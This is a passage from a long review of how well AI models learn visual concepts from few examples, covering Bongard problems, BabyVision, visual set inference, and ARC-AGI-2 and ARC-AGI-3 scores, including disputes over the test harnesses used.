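In one of its examples, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three of their tries. The models reported what such a bubble would normally contain. A learner with this habit would have trouble with near misses, since it might replace the unfamiliar detail that makes an object new with a familiar one. Su and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't know how common it is.

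They also caution that their scores don't measure perception alone. A model can get a question wrong because it misunderstood the task, reasoned badly or gave its answer in an unexpected form, and the judge can also make mistakes. Each question comes with a single picture and no worked examples, so the test can reveal features that a model fails to report, but not whether the model could learn a concept from the features it does report.

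Guo and colleagues come closer to testing inference, because they rejected any question that could be answered by looking more carefully at the picture. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and another is why someone stops running after a bus. They sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into errors about what is visible (53%), errors about what is not visible, such as motives or hidden objects (41%), and errors of logic (5%).

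The division depends heavily on one category. Missing a decisive visual cue accounts for 21% of all failures, and the researchers count it among the errors about unseen things, but it could just as well be a failure to see. Moving it would raise the share of perception errors to 74% and reduce the share of errors about unseen things to about 20%. The low share of logic errors doesn't show that models are good at finding rules either, because these questions draw on familiar knowledge about cars, buses and people and don't require learning a new category from labelled examples.

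A model can sometimes correct a perception error by looking again. Guo and colleagues ran four models on 388 of the questions inside a harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it keeps between steps. The harness let the models inspect the material repeatedly, and their failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors about size and fit from 137 to 105. But the models mistook things that overlap in a picture for things that line up in space about as often as before (101 times, compared with 102). A model learning what a dax is might notice a small notch on another look, but it probably still couldn't tell whether a handle is attached to the dax or belongs to a cup behind it.

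## Finding what several pictures share, with and without words

Visual abstraction means finding what a few images have in common while ignoring how they differ. In the Gavagai Benchmark's artificial pictures, the relevant feature was always a shape, texture or pattern, and the full hint included this information. Someone who holds up several daxes may have a less obvious feature in mind, such as how their parts fit together. The learner then has to work out what kind of feature to look for.

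### Six pictures against six

The classic test of this ability comes from Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*. A Bongard problem has six pictures on the left that fit a concept and six on the right that don't, and the solver must state in words a rule that separates them. The relevant feature changes from problem to problem, so a solver can't prepare a list of features in advance.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, use Bongard problem 19 as an example. Each shape has a "neck", a narrow part that joins two wider ones. The neck is horizontal in the pictures on the left and vertical in those on the right. The solver has to stop looking at each shape as a whole, pick out the neck, and compare its direction across the twelve pictures. Whether the neck is a new feature or a combination of familiar ones is a separate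 question. Bongard meant people to solve the problems in order, and number 18 is about whether a shape has a neck, so they encounter the neck before they have to judge its direction.

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) tested people and vision-language models on the problems. OpenAI's o1 was the best of the models. Langenfeld and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alone and as part of a system that checks rules with small programs. The table combines the two studies and leaves out problem 1.

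| Solver | Problems solved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Five best people, on average | about 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 51 |
| All people, on average | about 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 |
| o1 | 43 |
| GPT-4o with programs | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 24 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models could do in late 2026. Even so, two of them came close to the average person's score.

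A solver can solve a problem without finding the intended concept, because any rule that separates the twelve pictures counts. In problem 10, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. GPT-4o answered "Shape not a quadrilateral", and both human judges accepted it. A pentagon would also fit that rule, though it isn't a triangle. Six pictures on each side leave fewer possible definitions than a single picture of a dax, but they can still leave several.

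### Checking rules with programs

Some rules are easy to state but hard to apply exactly. In Bongard problem 11, the shapes on one side are elongated and those on the other are compact. A program can measure how close a shape is to a circle, but it also needs a cutoff between the two groups, and a language model is unlikely to guess that cutoff correctly.

In the system that Langenfeld and colleagues built, the model first looks at all the pictures and proposes twelve rules. It writes six of them after seeing the solutions to the three preceding problems, and the other six after seeing the solutions to three random ones. It then turns a proposed rule into short Python programs that take a picture and decide which side it belongs to. Where a program needs a number, the model only gives a range. A search method called Bayesian optimisation tries 15 values from this range, using the earlier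 results to choose the next value, and keeps the one that works best. The score of a program π is the share of the example pictures that it labels correctly:

score(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(x) = y}

Here N is the number of examples, y is the correct side for picture x, and the term in braces is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If the best score is below 1, the model revises the program once and the search runs again. With five examples from each side, a program needs a score of at least 0.9, which allows one mistake. If no program reaches that score, the model compares the pictures itself. Otherwise, the highest-scoring programs vote on new pictures.

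To see where programs help, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct rule and five pictures from each side, then had it classify the remaining two. It was right 83.5% of the time by its own judgement, 82.1% with programs alone, and 86.5% with both. The averages hide a difference between kinds of rule:

| What the rule is about | Own judgement | Programs alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level concepts | 0.904 | 0.858 | 0.919 |
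| Number | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.833 |
| Sameness | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Size | 0.972 | 0.931 | 0.958 |
| Spatial relations | 0.744 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

Programs helped most with spatial relations, which are easy to calculate once written as code. They did worst with number, probably because the solver often has to decide what counts as one object before counting.

The rise from 44 to 51 solved problems is weaker evidence that the programs help. According to the published lists of answers, the full system solved 13 problems that Claude had missed when working alone, but missed 6 that Claude had solved. If each of these 19 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The full system also had twelve attempts at each rule and saw solutions to other problems, and the researchers did not test these advantages without the programs.

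Number 19 was one of the six that the system lost. Claude on its own had correctly answered that the main connecting part runs horizontally on one side and vertically on the other. The system produced a long rule about balanced left and right halves, which only one of the two judges accepted. GPT-4o, using the same system, proposed a curve that narrows into a "neck". That is the right part of the shape, but it appears on both sides, so it doesn't distinguish them.

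A program can only check a rule that the model has proposed. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the hollow side of an arc. Models had done as well as people or better on earlier problems about hollows and about triangles, but the system never proposed the rule that combines the two. Langenfeld and colleagues think models are generally weak at combining concepts that they can recognise separately.

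### Did the models remember the answers?

Bongard's problems have been in print for more than fifty years, so the problems and their solutions may be in a model's training data. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides, so that positive examples became negative ones. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.835 to 0.838 for Claude and from 0.775 to 0.771 for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' performance.

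But they ran this check on the task in which the prompt gives the model the correct rule. The models apparently did not depend on remembering which side a particular picture belongs to, but the check can't show whether they remembered the rule, because remembering it is no advantage on this task.

Swapping the sides would not be a strong test of rule-finding either, because a model that remembers that problem 19 is about horizontal and vertical necks only has to reverse the two halves of the rule. The 44 and 51 solved problems could therefore include some remembered solutions. Claude cannot have remembered the solutions to all the problems, since it failed on about half, but finding out how many it can work out would require problems with unpublished rules.

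### New pictures for old rules

Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, kept Bongard's rules but made new pictures for them. One rule might be "vertical", which a tree, a building or a standing person can illustrate. A model described hand-picked photographs and wrote variations on the descriptions. An image generator then turned these into realistic pictures. Human reviewers rejected 30% of the pictures, and the rest made up 5,400 problems, a hundred for each of 54 originals.

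The researchers tested four open models, all old by late 2026. The best at choosing the correct rule from a list, InternVL2.5 78B, was right 91% of the time with two options and 57% with sixteen, where guessing would give 6%. With sixteen options, it was right about three-quarters of the time for rules about shape, size or branching, but less than half the time for rules about contours, rotation or angles.

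When the models had to put a new picture on the correct side, all four scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. A simple program that compared the new picture with the examples by overall similarity scored 52%. A model can choose the right rule from sixteen options and still be unable to sort one picture. The wrong options came from other problems, so a vague impression that the pictures have something to do with size could be enough to choose correctly, whereas sorting a picture requires knowing the exact rule and applying it carefully.

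Describing the pictures first helped. Given captions written by InternVL2.5 instead of the pictures, InternVL2.5 itself sorted 57% correctly and Qwen2-VL sorted 58%. In a version of the test with more varied pictures, DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, sorted 56% correctly from captions of two pictures per side and 70% from captions of six. Variety also made rules easier to identify. InternVL2.5 chose the right rule out of sixteen on 50% of the problems with the least varied pictures and 62% of those with the most varied. Varied examples rule out more definitions, as the striped wooden dog did for "dax".

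In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) adapted concepts from Bongard's problems and similar tests into 62 basic rules, such as "more outlined objects than filled ones". They used a program to generate the pictures for 108,797 problems, and trained several open models on 86,000 of the problems. One model, UniLIP, improved from 64% to 85% at choosing the correct rule when the rules were familiar but the pictures were new. On 24 combinations of rules absent from training, it improved from 38% to 66%. The close negatives in these problems meet one condition but break the other, so a model that detects only one condition can't separate the two sides. Training therefore helps with the weakness that number 75 exposed, although new combinations remain harder than familiar rules.

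### What may get lost in words

The solution to a Bongard problem is a sentence. But people can also see that several outlines bend in the same way without being able to describe how. If models reason only in words, they might be unable to form concepts like this, even when the vision encoder has captured the outlines.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabyVision* that models have a "verbalization bottleneck": they translate an image into a language-like form before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express faithfully. The translation can keep "a red car on a road" but loses the precise curve of an edge or the exact point where two lines cross. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had to find the piece that fits a gap in a pattern of hexagons. It chose the wrong one after describing the candidates in phrases such as one having a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck",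 whereas a person would compare the outlines directly.

A test published in January 2026 has 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line, finding a matching shadow or completing a pattern. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. On a 20-question version, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school.

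By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, at 68.5%, the highest of its four models. Adults still score about 26 points higher, but the gap was 44 points in January. If words impose a fixed limit on such models, the limit must be much higher than the January scores suggested.

The detailed results don't fit the explanation neatly. Following a line through crossings should be especially hard to do in words, and Gemini 3 Pro got only 13% of questions right when it had to connect items along tangled lines. But its best score across the 22 kinds of question, 83%, was on another curve-tracing task. It scored only 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional pile, even though the answer is a single number. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the hidden blocks, which a model has to imagine, but it could also be a problem with counting.

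Their account of how models work also goes beyond their evidence. The model can use image tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, throughout its answer. Its written reasoning about "shoulders" and "necks" therefore may not include everything that influenced its choice.

A training experiment gives the idea some support. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved in three of the four groups of questions, but its score in the fourth, visual tracking, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that the training improved the model's verbal reasoning, which helps little with following a line. But the fall is hardly more than the model's normal variation between runs.

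### Giving a model something like a mental image

If words are the obstacle, a model should improve when it can also reason in another form. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on puzzles in which the answer options are themselves pictures. They added a small network that has to predict, from the language model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents the correct option's picture. During training, the model tried to minimise

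text error + β · ‖ĥ − h‖²

where ĥ is the predicted list, h is the true one, and β sets how much the visual prediction matters. The model still gives its answer in words, but the training pushes its internal state to preserve what the right answer looks like.

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with and without this addition, which separates its effect from the effect of practice:

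| Version | Score on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5% |
| Ordinary training | 62.3% |
| Training with visual prediction | 68.1% |
| The full method, with a further round of training | 73.8% |
| People | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% with no special training. Ordinary training on text answers and written reasoning accounts for 27 points of the improvement, and visual prediction for another 6. Most of the improvement therefore required no special visual form of reasoning.

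Visual prediction unexpectedly helped most, by 12 points, on questions that Li and colleagues class as using learned knowledge of the world. On questions about spatial structure, where words should be least adequate, the score fell from 63.7% to 61.1%. This reversed in the further round of training, where models with visual prediction scored 69.0% on the spatial questions and those without it scored 65.5%. The results are good evidence that a visual training signal helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preserving information that words would lose.

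These findings seem to conflict with those of Pawlonka and colleagues, whose models did better when they worked from descriptions. But each of Bongard's rules fits in a sentence, so a good caption can contain everything the solver needs. The models may also have had trouble handling a dozen pictures at once, and captions would help with that. Describing pictures should hurt only when people wouldn't think to mention the shared feature or couldn't describe it precisely.

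### Showing a concept without naming it

A task can avoid words in both input and output if the model receives pictures and answers with one. *Show Me Examples* (Stracke, Bauer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a task of this kind, called Visual Concept Inference from Sets. The model sees a few context images, which define a dimension such as colour, and one query image, which supplies a value on that dimension, such as blue. It must then generate a new image with that value.

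Suppose the context shows a red circle, a red square and a red star in different sizes and places. They share a colour, so colour is the dimension. If the query is a large blue triangle, any blue object is a correct answer. If the context had shown circles of different colours, the dimension would be shape, and any triangle would be correct.

With photographs, the dimension is a level in a hierarchy of categories. If the context shows several kinds of feline and the query is a tiger, the model should draw another tiger. If the context shows a wider range of animals, any feline is acceptable. The context is still ambiguous, since four felines are also four animals. The intended answer follows the same logic as the size principle, by which four Dalmatians suggest "Dalmatian" rather than "dog".

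Stracke and colleagues trained their own model for the task. A network called the set learner reads the encoded context images together and produces four directions, d₁ to d₄, in the space of the vision encoder's lists of numbers. The system then measures how far the query's list e extends along each direction, and adds up only those parts:

sᵢ = ⟨e, dᵢ⟩

e_proj = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + s₄d₄

Suppose, for simplicity, that a list has only two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and that the query's list is (3, 5). If the context is about colour, the set learner should produce the direction (1, 0). The dot product of (3, 5) and (1, 0) is 3, so the projected list is (3, 0), which keeps the colour and drops the shape. An image generator receives only this projected list, so it has to make up everything else.

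A model could get a nearly perfect accuracy score by copying the query, because a copy always has the right value. The researchers therefore also scored variety by comparing a model's range of drawings when the context is broad and when it is narrow. The highest possible variety score is 1.87. The general models in the table are BAGEL and ILLUME+, two open systems that can read and draw images. Visual Prompting is an earlier method that the researchers trained on the same task.

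| System | Accuracy, averaged over dimensions | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Stracke and colleagues' model | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| Visual Prompting | 39.2% | 0.84 |
| ILLUME+ | 37.2% | 0.57 |
| BAGEL | 26.1% | 0.46 |
| Copying the query | nearly perfect | 0.47 |
| Random images | nearly zero | 0.77 |

The new model's advantage depends on how accuracy is averaged. Its accuracy is 60.2% when averaged over the possible query values, only about five points higher than that of Visual Prompting and ILLUME+.

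The set learner uses the context, since its accuracy on this second average fell from 60.2% to 39.8% when random images replaced two of five context images. It also works with very few examples. Going from two context images to seven raised the first average only from 54.1% to 56.5%. The model scored 47.6% with context images from categories it had not seen in training.

The researchers gave general models an easier version, in which the query shows two things, such as a dog and a vehicle, and the context determines which one to draw. Human experts judged 100 drawings from each model. Two Google image models from 2025, neither trained on the task, were right 46% of the time (Nano Banana) and 40% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), compared with 93% for the specially trained model. A model that chose between the two things at random would be right about half the time.

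The concepts in this task have names, even though the task itself needs no words. Stracke and colleagues built the photograph version from WordNet, a database of English words, and gave the general models the hierarchy of category names in the prompt. A system could therefore solve it by naming the shared category, such as "feline", and then drawing an example, so the test doesn't show whether models can abstract something that has no name. The closest evidence comes from a small test with similar-looking bird species. When matching birds to one example each of five species, the projected lists gave 72.3% accuracy and a standard way of simplifying the encoder's lists gave 71.8%, so the inferred directions hardly helped with these finer differences.

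### Can a model have a concept it can't draw?

Many people know what a horse looks like but can't draw one well. A model might likewise identify what a set of pictures has in common but still produce a bad picture, in which case a drawing test would underestimate its ability to find what they share.

In RuleForge, Xu and colleagues also asked their models to produce new scenes by writing programs that place shapes on a canvas. They stated the rule in words, so the models didn't have to infer it. Before training, UniLIP chose the correct rule for 64% of the familiar problems, but only 3% of the scenes it produced obeyed the rule it had been given. After training, 71% of its scenes did. Programs that didn't run counted as failures, so many of the early failures may have happened because UniLIP didn't know how to write programs for this canvas.

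Drawing can also be harder than answering in words. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their BabyVision questions so that a model could mark the solution on the picture, hoping to avoid the verbalization bottleneck. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. It solved none of the mazes, while Gemini 3 Pro, answering in text, solved 30% of the mazes in the original test. The two tests are not directly comparable, but failing to draw a path through a maze is poor evidence that a model can't find one.

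This defence works less well for the easier version of Visual Concept Inference from Sets. The model only has to draw a dog or a vehicle, which image generators do well, and the query picture contains both. If it draws the dog when the context shows vehicles, poor drawing ability doesn't explain the error, though the model may still have misunderstood the instructions or tend to reproduce the most prominent thing in the picture.

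The errors of the two open systems are more ambiguous. In Stracke and colleagues' count of 100 drawings from each, BAGEL copied the query 33 times, drew something unrelated 30 times, and drew the wrong concept only 10 times. For ILLUME+, the numbers were 21, 36 and 18. Stracke and colleagues attribute most failures to not finding the shared concept, but only the drawings of a wrong concept are clear evidence of that. A system could just as easily produce an unrelated picture if it found the concept and then lost it while drawing. In the main test, ILLUME+ had to name the shared category before drawing, but the researchers scored only the drawings. Scoring the names would have shown how often it had found the concept.

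## Grid puzzles and unfamiliar games

The answer to a grid puzzle is a picture made of coloured squares, which a model can write out as rows of numbers, so poor drawing can't explain a wrong answer. The best-known puzzles of this kind are the ARC-AGI tasks, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, each task shows a few grids before and after a change. The grids have up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

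Here is a made-up task in which each number is a colour and a dot marks a background square:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 · · | 3 3 · · | · · · 2 | · · · · | · · 8 · |
| 3 · · · | 3 · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · |
| · · · 1 | · · · · | · 5 5 · | · 5 5 · | 4 · · · |
| · · · · | · · · · | · 5 5 · | · 5 5 · | 4 4 4 · |

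The natural rule is that the larger shape stays and the smaller one disappears, so the answer is the new grid without the 8. But "keep the colour with the highest number" also fits both examples, and it would remove the 4s instead. A solver that receives the grids as numbers might think of this second rule, but people who see them in colour wouldn't, because green isn't higher than blue.

### From 3% to 95.8%

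The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in the task it is about to solve. In March 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules often have several steps or depend on symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an original ARC task.

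Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. That December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the highest of any commercial model that ARC Prize had verified. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. Both of these models score 98.5% on the original tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1.

Competition entries, which must run without internet access on limited hardware, have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

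Comparing these scores with people's is harder. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited more than 400 members of the public, gave each task to between two and ten of them, and kept only tasks that at least two had solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore means that every task is solvable. It isn't any one person's score, and a task could qualify even if most people who tried it failed.

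The tasks are also more familiar to models than they were in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. It believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. This suggests that the model was very familiar with the format, though not that it had seen the test tasks, which are private. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore good evidence that a model can find a new rule in a kind of puzzle it has probably seen many times.

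### Numbers or pictures

As in the Gemini example, the grids usually reach a model as text, so the vision encoder plays no part. A model that reads "8" can't mistake one colour for another or lose a small square when it averages neighbouring patches. But text makes shapes harder to find. Squares that touch side by side are next to each other in the text, while a square and the one below it can be up to 30 numbers apart. To treat the three 3s in the first example as one shape, a model has to work out that the last 3 lies directly under the first.

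In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues compared how models including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed when given grids as numbers and as images. They used ConceptARC, a set of fairly simple ARC-style tasks, each designed around a basic concept such as inside and outside, top and bottom, or same and different. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

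The best models were about as accurate as people when the grids were given as numbers, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the grids were given as images. The researchers also judged whether each stated rule was wrong, captured the intended concept, or fitted the examples in an unintended way, as "keep the colour with the highest number" does in the made-up task. Even the most accurate models gave unintended rules much more often than people did. With images, however, the models often stated the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid.

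Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well these models found the concepts in text and understate how well they found them in pictures. Part of the drop probably comes from the strict scoring. A model can see that the larger shape stays but misplace it by one square, which makes the whole answer wrong. Wang and colleagues similarly found that most failures on Mini-ARC began with misreading the grid. The stated rules are imperfect evidence, though, because a model may not have used the rule it gives.

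These models date from 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The finding about unintended rules is still relevant to newer scores, because ARC-AGI-2 scores whether a grid is correct, not how the model arrived at it.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues used no language. They placed each grid on a larger canvas, like an ordinary image, and trained a standard image-processing network to turn the "before" picture into the "after" picture. They trained the network only on ARC data, then trained it further on each new task's examples. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

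So a system can find many of these rules without words, but it has to change its weights for each task, which is slower than learning from examples in a prompt. The title is also overstated, since language models that read numbers now do far better on the same tasks. The concepts are visual in the sense that the rules concern shapes and positions, but a solver can find the rules without visual input.

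### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, someone has already chosen examples that reveal the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, the solver must find them. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. The games come with no explanation of what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The standard prompt contains little more than the information that the model is playing a game and should try to win.

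Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. In the game ls20, for example, stepping on a switch changes an icon in a distant part of the screen. A player who notices the connection can use it later. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would help little.

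A player can also test its guesses, which a learner with only one picture of a dax cannot do. If the player suspects that blue squares are walls, it can try walking into one. Each move may produce the positive or negative example it needs.

Moves are costly, however, because the score depends on how many a player uses. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

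Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0. The sixth level counts six times as much as the first, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, a model that completes only the first three can therefore score at most

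(1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 29%

The ARC Prize Foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and accepted it only if at least two completed every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, this shows that people can solve the games, but not that most people solve all of them. The comparison figure h also excludes everyone who failed the level. A score of 100% therefore means matching typical successful players, which is harder than matching the average person who played.

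### What the model receives

According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the game sends a grid of colour numbers and a list of permitted actions at each step. The harness can then pass the numbers to the model unchanged, turn them into a picture, or add tools and a memory.

The format in which a model receives a grid can make a large difference. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in several forms. With the grid as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls and never finished. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the layout and could write programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people.

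Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits performance on these games. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model on one level with a single trial of each version. In a second experiment, on a harder level of ls20, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in 6 actions after reading a description of the objects and how they worked. That description included the rules of the game, which players are supposed to discover for themselves. The result shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had failed earlier because it couldn't see the objects or because it couldn't learn what they do.

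Banwait's own system separates facts about the grid from guesses about what each object is for. Ordinary code calculates the facts, such as which squares connect, and these were right on all 23 games that weren't used to design the system. The guesses, which are made from a single frame, were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. The system therefore gives the model each guess together with an action that would test it. Even a perfect reading of one frame doesn't determine most of a game's rules, much as seeing one dax clearly doesn't determine what else is a dax.

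Other results suggest that models can succeed even when grids are given as numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one supplied by researchers at Duke University, and argues from this that the grid format was not what held models back. On another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that beat every level without screenshots.

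### GPT-6 Astra

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for months. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores began to rise in July 2026. The next table lists scores on games the organisers have not published. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

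| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported it in November, while Faisal puts it at 81.2%. Fable 5.2 is the best model in that harness by either figure. ARC Prize lists it at 97.72% without naming the harness, but a score so far above the standard one presumably comes from an adapter.

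ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If this figure covers every level, it must refer to runs with the adapter, because a model that did so well would score above 90%. Astra learned from very little experience but used a great deal of computing, which the comparison leaves out because it counts only actions in the game. A model can think for an unlimited time before each move. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while people received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

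ARC Prize also noticed that Astra recorded what it had learned in its own shorthand. A sample that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". The sample records the current level, which way a central piece faces, the lengths of several moving parts and which control carries out each operation. In other notes, Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules. The model can use these rules to predict what a move will do without trying it, and can apply a rule from one level to the next.

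Claude Opus 5 had done something similar two months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. Such notes may express new concepts or only new combinations of familiar ones, but they apply to positions the model has not yet seen. They also let people check what the model has learned, which a correct grid in ARC-AGI-2 does not.

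It is less clear how much the notes contributed to the scores. ARC Prize observed them in a model that played well, but didn't report testing the model without them. Harnesses that require written rules provide some evidence that such rules help. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 played all the games, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus scored below 80. Keeping the better result for each game gave a score of about 99%.

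However, this was on the 25 public games, which the organisers regard as easier and unsuitable for measuring progress. To illustrate this, they released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

The competition used hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that uses a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter open model. The model tests ideas with short runs of actions and saves confirmed and rejected rules in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. As with the staged procedure of Ogata and colleagues, the model doesn't have to remember which ideas the evidence has ruled out. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the files helped.

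### The argument over harnesses

OpenAI objected to the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

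OpenAI then kept the reasoning and condensed the history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that it tests every model in the same way, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for both kinds of harness.

OpenAI gave only the higher figure, 99.9%, when it announced GPT-6 Astra, and said that the model "saturates" the test. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

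That article's headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol also had a harness that kept its reasoning, yet it reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. The adapter also can't explain an eightfold improvement in the standard harness. The highest scores required both a strong model and a strong harness.

It is also uncertain whether preserved reasoning makes the adapter work. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should have left little private reasoning to preserve. The adapter's handling of long histories may matter more, or the model may do enough of its thinking in its replies. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

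The adapter's score is more informative than the standard score about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't understand the game. The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model can decide what to write down for later. Even GPT-6.2 Astra loses almost a third of the available credit on that measure. In these games, whether a model keeps what it has learned depends in large part on the harness.

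### From coloured squares to photographs

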